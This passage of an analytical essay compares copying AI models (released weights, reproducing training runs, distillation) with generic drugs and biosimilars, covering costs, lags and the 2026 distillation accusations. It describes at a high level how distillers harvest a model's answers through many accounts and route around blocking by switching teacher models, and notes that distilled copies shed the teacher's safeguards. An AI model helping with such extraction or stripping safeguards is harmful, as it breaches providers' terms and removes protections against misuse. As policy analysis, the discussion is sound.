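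In other cases the weights are identical, but the original developer runs them with software it hasn't released. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure along with the weights. The company says its service can reuse earlier calculations for more than 90% of the input in coding work. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for reused input and $3 for new input, so a customer with 90% reuse pays an average of $0.57 per million input tokens. A host that can reuse fewer calculations has to do more computation for the same answer.

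Software can affect quality as well as cost. A program using K3 has to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, and Moonshot warns that output may become "highly unstable" if it doesn't. Two hosts with identical weights may therefore offer noticeably different services, just as two tablets with the same active ingredient can release it differently. A customer would have to test both services to know whether they are equivalent.

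### What the file leaves out

Someone who downloads a model doesn't gain the ability to train the next version. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer could not have used Llama 2's released weights to build Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data. Fine-tuning can adapt an existing model, but a larger model or a different architecture generally requires a new training run, even if the training recipe is public.

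This may understate how useful the weights are to a competitor. A competitor can study them, fine-tune them, and use the model to write training examples or code for its own project, but it still has to find the rest of the data and enough computing power.

The inability to develop new products matters more in AI than in generic drugs. Aspirin works as well as it did a century ago, so a company can keep selling it without inventing another painkiller. A model that is close to the frontier today may be well behind it in a year. A business built on someone else's released weights then depends on that developer, or another one, to release something better.

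### Why a developer can't recall its weights

If a generic turns out to be unsafe, the FDA can withdraw its approval and the manufacturer can recall the drug. Pharmacies stop selling it, and any tablets left in cupboards eventually run out or expire. Released weights are files, so they don't run out, and anyone with a copy can make more. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out.

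Copies spread quickly even without a leak. One Hugging Face user has a copy of a Kimi K2 model under the name "aura-v1", and another account stores the files of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If Moonshot deleted its own page, those copies would remain, along with any on private computers. The K3 licence has no clause allowing Moonshot to withdraw permission from everyone who has the model.

Correcting a fault is difficult for the same reason. Moonshot can update its own service for all its customers at once, but it can only offer a new file to people who run K3 themselves. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness* that developers of open-weight models can't patch or enforce safeguards on copies that others hold. By contrast, Johnson & Johnson could at least change the stoppers in every new Eprex syringe.

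A drug's chemical structure, like a model's released weights, cannot be recalled once published, so the contrast between the two is smaller than it first appears. Regulators control dangerous drugs mainly through the factories and pharmacies that supply them. Large AI models also depend on physical equipment, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, which can afford the necessary chips and expertise. That obstacle will probably shrink as chips improve and compression lets people run the same models on fewer of them.

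## Whether reproducing a frontier training run is like developing a biosimilar

A company that wants to match a model whose weights are secret has to train its own. The cost is similar to that of developing a biosimilar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and most estimates for a biosimilar fall between $100 million and $200 million. But pretraining takes weeks or months, while developing a biosimilar takes seven to ten years.

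A company developing a biosimilar and one reproducing a frontier training run also both lack the originator's full recipe, which is secret. Each has to find its own process and adjust it until the result is good enough. How far the comparison holds depends on which parts of that work are slow and expensive.

### What a reproduction needs

| Ingredient | Closest counterpart in a biosimilar project | Where the match fails |
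|---|---|---|
| Training data | The cell line | Anyone can download much of the text, but a biosimilar maker has to create its own cells |
| Computing power | Tanks and purification equipment | Chips improve quickly, so the same computation gets cheaper every year |
| Training code | Manufacturing instructions | Developers publish much of the code free of charge |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Growing conditions that adjust the protein's sugars | The tasks teach new skills, while growing conditions only adjust a protein whose sequence is known |
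| Failed experiments | Cell lines and settings that miss the targets | Small models give quick results, but cells need time to grow |
| Experienced staff | Process engineers | The match is close, since people in both industries take methods with them when they change jobs |

A reinforcement-learning task consists of a problem and a way to check the answer, such as a programming exercise with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI reports that models typically need such training at large scale to reason well across many kinds of work. A company trying to catch up will therefore probably have to build its own tasks and the systems that run them. It can measure a rival's score on a coding test, but it can't tell from the score which training tasks produced it.

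Staff can cost as much as hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that chips and staff were the largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Energy was 2% to 6% of the total. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

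Much of a biosimilar's budget and schedule goes to studies in patients and a regulator's review, which have no counterpart in AI. But a biosimilar maker can work out the protein's amino acid sequence from a vial of the original, while a model's answers don't give a competitor the model's weights or training method.

### Why repeating a recipe rarely gives the same weights

Even a company with the full recipe would probably end up with slightly different weights, partly because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 in that order gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also round. They split long sums into parts and work on them simultaneously, and the order in which they combine the parts can change with the chip, the software and the number of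 machines. Each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so a tiny difference early on can grow.

Hatta regards this as a solvable engineering problem. In one project he cites, researchers recorded the random choices made during training, replayed them, and patched the operations that gave varying results. They reproduced seven models exactly, one of them commercial. But one method of making a model give identical answers every time initially cut its output by about 60%, and later work reduced the loss to about a third. Hatta accepts that it isn't realistic to demand full reproducibility of a trillion-weight model from most organisations at 2026 prices.

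A competitor has little reason to pay to reproduce a model's exact weights, since its customers want a model that works as well. A reproduction therefore has to be judged by whether it performs similarly, much as a biosimilar's properties have to fall within a range. In AI, however, researchers set their own range for each study.

### How long it took to match GPT-3

The most detailed case study, now several years old, is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier traced how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and kept it on its own servers. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture as GPT-3 and its benchmark performance differed from GPT-3's by no more than 2%.

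By that standard, OPT-175B was the first success. Meta released it in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was also the first model as good as GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could obtain, although they had to apply to Meta for them. Cottier's estimates for the two projects are below, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
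| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier estimated that Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that another four months passed between the end of training and publication. Meta therefore began about 16 months into the 23-month period. By contrast, development work fills most of the seven to ten years a biosimilar takes.

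Cottier thought the cost of computing was the main obstacle for organisations that wanted a model like GPT-3, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train one. Data was a minor expense. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, and a typical project spent around 31 times as much on computing. Price and Rai's view that well-curated data is a strong barrier may fit reinforcement-learning tasks better than web text, because skilled people have to design the tasks.

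Money could partly replace experience. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories had the skills and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with $2 million for computing. With $10 million, a company could afford more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough.

Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they lacked a clear idea of how useful such a model would be and how predictably language models improved with size. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

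This record probably makes reproduction look easier than it is today. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a paper, and much of the remaining know-how became public while others were catching up, including free training software from NVIDIA that Meta built on. Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less in future, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that public knowledge of how companies build the most advanced models is limited. Someone trying to match a current frontier model therefore starts with less public information about the method than Meta had.

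### Experiments and unwritten knowledge

By Cottier's figures, the final run accounted for about a quarter of the computing cost of each of GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and preliminary tests and failed attempts accounted for the rest. Although Meta had OpenAI's paper to guide it in building OPT-175B, it still spent most of its computing budget finding out how to make the method work.

More recent evidence from China fits this pattern. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two developers with far less computing power than the leading American laboratories, spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that companies borrowing ideas from the frontier still have to spend computing power testing them. That is a reasonable reading, but the two companies also do original research, so some of the experiments would be unrelated to catching up.

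The biosimilar comparison works best here. A biosimilar maker tries many cell lines and growing conditions before its protein matches the original. The originator's notes would help only partly, because the settings suit a different factory. An AI developer also has to adapt a published method to its own chips, data and software.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) measured how much of this knowledge is missing from research papers. Li, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that read a machine-learning paper, wrote code for its method and ran it. They tested the agent on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time-series work such as forecasting, and network analysis. For each paper, they compared the agent's results with the original code's and expressed the difference as a share of the larger figure. If the original scored 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the gap was 10%.

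The average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system. The gap ranged from about 3% for long-term forecasting to 25% for anomaly detection. The agent had three kinds of help beyond the paper: code from related papers, feedback from running its own attempts, and general lessons it drew from reproducing other work. Li and colleagues removed each kind of help in turn and repeated the tests on recommendation systems and time series. Without feedback from its own runs, the gap rose from about 10% to about 50%. Without the general lessons, it rose to between 37% and 39%.

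The agent could therefore recover much of what the papers left out by trial and error. But the methods in these papers are small enough to run repeatedly, and the agent could compare each attempt with the published result before trying again. Pretraining a frontier model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a developer can't repeat the run 20 times to find a mistake. It has to experiment on smaller models and hope that the lessons still apply at full size. Biosimilar makers face the same problem when they move from laboratory vessels to commercial tanks.

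### A small model for $4,400

A university team can now afford the final run needed to match a small, older model. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), mostly from Tsinghua University, set out to match Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. They trained a model with about two billion weights on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. The run that first beat Qwen2-1.5B took two weeks and cost about $4,400. A longer run cost $6,900 and came close to the later Qwen2.5-1.5B.

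The cheaper model averaged 55.5% on 15 benchmarks, against 55.1% for Qwen2-1.5B, but the two differed widely on some of them. The cheaper model scored 41% on difficult reasoning problems, against 32% for Qwen2-1.5B, and 21% on writing computer programs, against 27%. Similarly, Henlius's copy of Humira matched the original's binding to TNF but not its sugars, and Henlius had to argue that the difference didn't matter to patients. An AI developer can report the average without having to justify such differences.

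The $4,400 covers one run of the finished recipe. It leaves out the cost of preparing the data, the experiments, the failed runs and labour. It also assumes a rate of only $0.31 an hour for each card. Companies seldom rent this card out, so Luo and colleagues estimated the rate by spreading the price of their own hardware over five years. If experiments took the same share of the computing as they did for GPT-3, the full computing bill would be closer to $18,000, which many university departments could still afford.

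The team also relied heavily on other people's releases. It took its architecture from Qwen3, a later Alibaba model, and its data mostly from public collections. To choose among data sources, it further trained a small released Qwen3 model on a sample from each and tested the results. A developer in 2024 couldn't have done the same, because much of this material didn't exist yet.

These figures can't safely be applied to frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 1,400 times as many weights as Puro-2B, and Luo and colleagues warn that their cards' limited memory could become a bottleneck for larger models. Even a small model can be expensive to reproduce from a public recipe. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-weight model whose developers released the data and settings, would cost about $719,000.

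### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Biosimilars have nothing like the fall in price that made Puro-2B possible. If reaching a certain level of performance costs C₀ today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

The table applies this to a frontier project that costs $300 million today, a figure chosen to fit the "hundreds of millions" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

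| Time after the original | Cost if g = 3 | Cost if g = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | $173 million | $122 million |
| 1 year | $100 million | $50 million |
| 2 years | $33 million | $8 million |
| 3 years | $11 million | $1.4 million |

A yearly factor of 3 fits the GPT-3 record well. Cottier estimates that the total computing cost fell from $49 million to $6 million in 23 months, or by a factor of 3.0 a year. The uncertainty is large, since taking opposite ends of his two confidence intervals gives yearly factors from 1.2 to 6.1.

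Other comparisons give yearly factors both below and above 3. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI policy, puts the cost of replicating a 2023 model in 2026 at under $10 million, compared with tens of millions for the original training. If that means a tenfold fall over three years, the yearly factor is 2.2. Luo and colleagues estimate that training Qwen2-1.5B would cost $84,000 at current rental prices. Their own model, trained about two years later, cost about a nineteenth of that, which gives a yearly factor of 4.4. Some of the difference comes from the low price they put on their own hardware.

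A factor of 6 is harder to support, but possible. By the time Meta released OPT-175B, other researchers had found that a smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing. If Meta had used that method, the yearly factor would have been a little over 5. The $33 million estimate is therefore better supported than the $8 million one. Both assume that trends measured on older or smaller models also hold for current frontier models.

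The savings come from both hardware and software. The chips Meta used for OPT-175B were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI used for GPT-3. Luo and colleagues found that doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers made their training about 1.3 times as cost-efficient, and a newer method of adjusting the weights gave a further gain of about 1.2 times. A better order for the training data, combined with averaging several late versions of the model, gave a gain of about 2.4 times. They caution against multiplying these figures because each comes from a separate comparison.

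Biosimilar development costs have not fallen in a similar way. Writers still use a cost estimate from 2009, and a steep decline since then would have been hard to miss. If costs had fallen by a factor of 3 each year, a biosimilar project that cost $150 million in 2009 would cost about a dollar in 2026. Regulators are now dropping trials, which saves tens of millions of dollars, but a company can make that saving only once. Cells take as long to grow as they did before, and six-month storage tests are no shorter.

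The frontier also advances while the cost of reaching an old capability falls. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the company that spent $300 million would spend about $1.7 billion two years later. A rival that waited two years and spent $33 million would have a model as good as the old one, but customers may expect something better by then.

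### Reproduction lags

The reproduction lag is the time between when one developer first reaches a capability and when another matches it through its own training. The lag was 23 months for GPT-3, and recent lags are much shorter. For open-weight models, Epoch AI's average for 2025 is about three months, while the lag on private benchmarks is eight to ten months. Epoch AI describes the gap between open models and the frontier as roughly constant over time.

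Researchers get these figures by counting the months between the leader first reaching a certain benchmark score and a follower matching it. The follower may have used a different architecture and different data, and it may be worse at anything the benchmarks don't test. Some followers trained on the leader's answers, so the measured lag can be shorter than it would be for a company working independently.

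How long it takes to copy an AI system depends on how closely the copy must match the original. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team with little more than a high-level description of AlphaFold 2's design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on the competition's proteins, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. The lag was therefore seven months only if 80% is close enough to count as a match.

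Publication dates can distort the lag too. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but didn't publish it until a year later, so for most of that year an outsider would have thought nobody had surpassed GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. If leading companies now keep their best models private for longer than their followers do, the lag between publications understates the real one.

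Under the cost formula, a $300 million capability would still cost $122 million to $173 million to reproduce after six months, so only a well-funded company could match it that soon by ordinary training. A company with $30 million would have to wait about two years if costs fell threefold a year, or about 15 months if they fell sixfold. Epoch AI points out that even a rich company that immediately understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for the training run.

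Some developers do better than the formula predicts. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. An improvement in method that large can let a poorer developer catch up much sooner than the average trend suggests, at least until richer developers adopt it too.

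### Whether the rival is really making a competing drug

A biosimilar maker has to imitate one particular product, but an AI developer can choose its own architecture, data and training methods, and nobody will reject its model for being unlike GPT-6. The developer therefore seems more like a company that develops a competing drug for the same disease. Humira and infliximab, for example, are different antibodies that both block TNF.

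The history of GPT-3 supports this objection. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate it, Meta's and one by the volunteer group EleutherAI, which had not succeeded. He found nine other models in the same class whose developers made small changes to published methods and trained their own models, rather than trying to copy GPT-3. Gopher, which was developed this way, was better than GPT-3. A biosimilar can't improve on its reference product like this, because a clear improvement would be a clinically meaningful difference.

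The competing-drug comparison also explains why secrecy protects AI developers less than it protects the makers of biologics. A biosimilar maker needs a process that produces one particular protein, with its sugars in the right range, while an AI developer can use any process that leads to good performance, and there are probably many. The most valuable thing an AI developer learns from a rival may be that something works. Once one antibody against TNF had helped patients with arthritis, other companies knew that blocking TNF was worth trying. GPT-3 had the same effect on Google and DeepMind, and Cottier's best guess was that it brought forward their work on larger language models by six months.

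But developing a new drug costs far more than developing a biosimilar, an average of $2.6 billion including failures, because the developer can't rely on anyone else's clinical trials. An AI developer has the same freedom as a company making a competing drug, but avoids that expense. It doesn't have to prove to a regulator that its model works, and customers can try the model on the day it comes out. The developer also runs less risk of total failure, because it can roughly predict how a larger model will perform from the performance of small ones.

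The objection is largely right about what the rival is trying to make, but it applies less to how the rival makes it. Like a biosimilar maker, an AI developer knows roughly what the finished product does, lacks the originator's process, and spends much of its budget on attempts that don't work. That similarity is a reason to expect a fast reproduction to be expensive, but it doesn't imply that reproduction would take seven to ten years.

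## Copying a model from its outputs by distillation

A developer that can't obtain a rival's weights may still be able to buy the rival model's answers and train its own model on them. Training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) is called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed, and no court has settled the question.

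### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the teacher, and records the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it is visible. It then discards wrong or unreadable answers and trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as a model in pretraining learns to predict text from the internet.

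In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and released them. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) describes how R1 produced about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections, which DeepSeek filtered and used to fine-tune the six models. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these models.

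A developer can make the training material better than the teacher's typical answer by filtering out wrong answers. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, a developer that asks eight times has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.4⁸) of getting at least one correct solution. This works only where the developer can check the answers, and it doesn't help with problems that the teacher never solves.

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues, in which the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, as well as from the words it produces. Suppose the teacher is about to name a piece of furniture and gives "sofa" a probability of 60%, "couch" 30% and "settee" 10%. In the original method, training reduces

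−Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each possible word w and q(w) is the student's. A company that sees only the answer might record the single word "couch". Its training reduces −ln q(couch), and nothing in that example shows that "sofa" was twice as likely. Averaged over many recorded answers, the two measures are equal, so the student can approach the same result either way, but it needs more examples.

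A developer shrinking its own model can see the full probabilities, as can anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" better describes what most people now call distillation.

### What distilled models can do

The Hindustan Times, citing a study published in July 2026, reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The conditions were favourable because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could record all of its reasoning, and because a computer can check the answers to most mathematics problems. The newspaper adds that matching a frontier model takes far more data.

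In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 32 billion weights. The distilled model did significantly better on every benchmark. A likely reason is that a weak model seldom solves hard problems by itself, so reinforcement learning has few successes to strengthen, whereas a teacher supplies complete solutions from the start. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that advancing beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

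A student model may need few examples. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reviews collections of distilled mathematics examples ranging in size from 1,000 to 3.2 million. Muennighoff and colleagues used the smallest to train a model that beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition problems. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Distillation probably taught it to use that knowledge more effectively.

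Evidence from the students' writing fits this explanation. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a distilled model with its base model and with models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model used logical connecting words much more often. It was also more likely to try several approaches to a problem and to comment on its own progress.

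Later students have scored higher on tests of this kind. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a student with four billion weights scored 88.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school pupils and 83.3% on the 2025 edition. It also beat some models eight times its size on several benchmarks. But using a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students learned more from short, simple reasoning, or from a mixture of short and long reasoning, than from the long reasoning of powerful models alone.

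The training material can be cheap. RLHF Book lists one public collection of reasoning examples with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or about 8,300 per prompt. If DeepSeek's 800,000 solutions averaged the same length, they would contain about 6.7 billion tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million tokens, so the whole set would cost about $170,000. The buyer would still need a pretrained model to use as the student. DeepSeek used other companies' released models, but a developer trying to approach the frontier needs a much larger one.

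### Purchased answers and purchased vials

Someone who distills a model from its answers, without access to its weights, is in much the same position as a company that copies Humira without the cells that make it. Both need many samples, because one vial doesn't show how batches vary and one answer reveals little about how the model handles other prompts. Both judge the copy by comparing it with the original.

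Henlius and a distiller use their samples differently. Henlius used the Humira it bought only to set targets for its own antibody, and put none of it into the production tanks. A distiller trains the student model directly on its samples, which changes the student's weights. Biosimilar production has no equivalent step, because feeding Humira to a cell line would not make the cells produce adalimumab, the drug's active ingredient.

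Distillation is closer to the drug case when the teacher grades the student's own answers and the developer uses those grades in reinforcement learning. The teacher then serves as a reference standard, and the student has to work out for itself how to produce a good answer, much as a biosimilar maker adjusts its process until its product's measurements match the original drug's. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude models as graders in this way.

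A vial is also a more complete sample than a set of answers, because it contains the whole protein. A distiller learns only how the teacher responds to the prompts the distiller chose, so the student may pick up some of the teacher's properties and miss others. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes internal research in which distilled models could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the training examples contained little about either subject. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this risk. The mechanism is still plausible, because examples of good reasoning can improve a student in many fields, while safeguards come from separate training that the distiller has no need to copy.

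### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. In September Anthropic published larger figures, which cover different firms and periods.

| Firm | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period of the September figure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
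| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | none |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges by five firms in five months. They all come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, an American policy organisation that wants to protect the country's lead, calls the figures from Anthropic's earlier disclosures "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Other accusers have similar interests. TechInformed's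 *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models.

Even if the totals are right, they overstate the amount of training material, so they are better evidence of how heavily the companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed back its answers, and that Moonshot saved at least a portion of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work on its training systems.

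At $25 per million tokens, the answers in 190 million exchanges would cost about $5 million if they averaged 1,000 tokens and about $40 million if they averaged 8,300. Anthropic hasn't published the answers' actual length, and these estimates leave out the prompts, which can be long in programming work. Still, either figure is well below the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch.

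The American government also made accusations of copying soon after Kimi K3 launched. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model.

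Anthropic's September report gives this claim limited support. It attributes a large distillation campaign to Moonshot, but describes it as aimed mostly at Opus, a less capable model than Fable. The only case it mentions that involved Fable or the related Mythos models was an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using data of this kind to train K3, and calls the claims "contested and unadjudicated". He also notes that K3's strongest results were in multi-step reasoning, tool use and coding, the skills Moonshot had allegedly targeted. This may be a sign that Moonshot used such data, but every developer is currently trying to improve these skills.

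Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, according to the Hindustan Times. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because a model could pick up either name from ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of text from both.

### How much distillation contributes

Distillation is probably worth more to a follower now than it was when R1 came out. Mint reports that American companies pay mathematicians and other experts to write model solutions, then spend heavily on trial and error. A competitor that collects the finished answers avoids much of both expenses. The Hindustan Times reports that American firms now devote more than half of their computing to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. For R1, Taboga cites figures, mostly DeepSeek's own, of $294,000 for reinforcement learning and $5.6 million for training the base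 model, so answers from another company's model could have replaced only about 5% of the total.

Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though the newspaper doesn't explain how he reached this estimate. If he is right, Chinese developers would still be less than a year behind without distillation, so it would account for an important part of their speed but not for most of their ability to keep up.

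In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them. The February disclosures cover how much data the Chinese labs collected, with little about how much their models improved, so Just Security goes too far in considering it clear from them that China's apparent efficiency didn't come from engineering alone. SCSP points out that you can't tell from benchmark scores how much of a company's progress is its own and how much came from distillation.

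Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who argues for open models, is more sceptical. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he accuses Anthropic of sharing "minimal technical evidence" while recommending policies that would hurt its competitors. He adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to be teachers, so a developer can distil without using Claude or ChatGPT. A good Chinese model is therefore not in itself evidence that its developer copied a closed American one. But the open-weight teacher may have been distilled from an American model, in which case the student would benefit from that model indirectly.

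Fedasiuk also thinks Washington exaggerates the effect. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending unauthorised distillation would slow Chinese progress without stopping it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for small independent laboratories because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

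Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because distillation could narrow the gap with the leading models but would make it hard to overtake them. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is fairly good evidence that distillation helps, since he had chosen to avoid it, although the decision would also be a convenient explanation if ByteDance's models were behind for other reasons.

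### Why imitation may fail on long tasks

Taboga doubts that a distiller can fully copy a model trained by reinforcement learning. A student that imitates recorded answers learns what to do in the situations the teacher reached. When it makes a mistake of its own, it may end up in a situation that none of its examples cover. If the student has a small probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

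1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If ε is 0.1%, the student has about a 10% chance of leaving the path in a task of 100 steps and a 63% chance in a task of 1,000. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised in situations its own mistakes created, so it has learned to recover from some of them. Taboga therefore expects distilled models to match their teachers more closely on short tests than on long tasks.

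The formula gives the chance of a departure, but a departure doesn't necessarily ruin the task. A programmer who names a file differently from a colleague can still finish the program. Recorded reasoning also includes some examples of recovery, such as R1's corrections after false starts, although the student will make mistakes that the teacher didn't. After imitation, a distiller can also train the student with reinforcement learning or have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. Both methods cover situations that the student itself reaches.

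K3's results make the argument harder to apply to Moonshot. At its release, K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long business projects that required spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Either Moonshot did much more than imitate Claude, or imitation works better on long tasks than Taboga expects. The first explanation seems more likely, since Moonshot had to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights in any case and has done original research on systems of cooperating AI agents.

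### What the countermeasures have achieved

Anthropic uses software to recognise and block requests that look like distillation, and may require customers it suspects to prove their identity. It also shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes distillation harder without much affecting ordinary users, since most of them don't need all the reasoning. A drug company can't withhold part of its product in this way. AbbVie has to put the complete antibody in every vial, because patients need all of it.

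According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its newest measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but may not remain effective. The measures, which include charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation, might cost the company about 5% to 7% of its revenue. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the first may overstate the measures' success because Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects.

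A reduction of this size might still leave distillers with a lot of material. If they had been collecting 190 million exchanges every five months, they would now get between 1.9 million and 19 million. The lower figure is more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, and the higher one exceeds Anthropic's February total. Anthropic's own research found that a model could improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Showing summaries instead of full reasoning may protect Claude more than the fall in volume does, because the student model then learns less from each exchange.

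The measures also can't affect data distillers already have, and a distiller can switch to another teacher model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's computer-security skills after safeguards made the attempt less productive. Zhipu then used an older Claude model and a leading model from another American company. One developer's defences may therefore protect its best model without slowing its competitors much.

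### Whether distillation is a third kind of copying

Distillation doesn't fit either drug regime. A copier with released weights has the whole model permanently, while a distiller gets only the behaviour its prompts bring out and can't collect more if the teacher's owner cuts off access. Like a biosimilar, the distilled model is an approximation, but making it takes much less trial and error because the student is trained directly on the teacher's successful answers.

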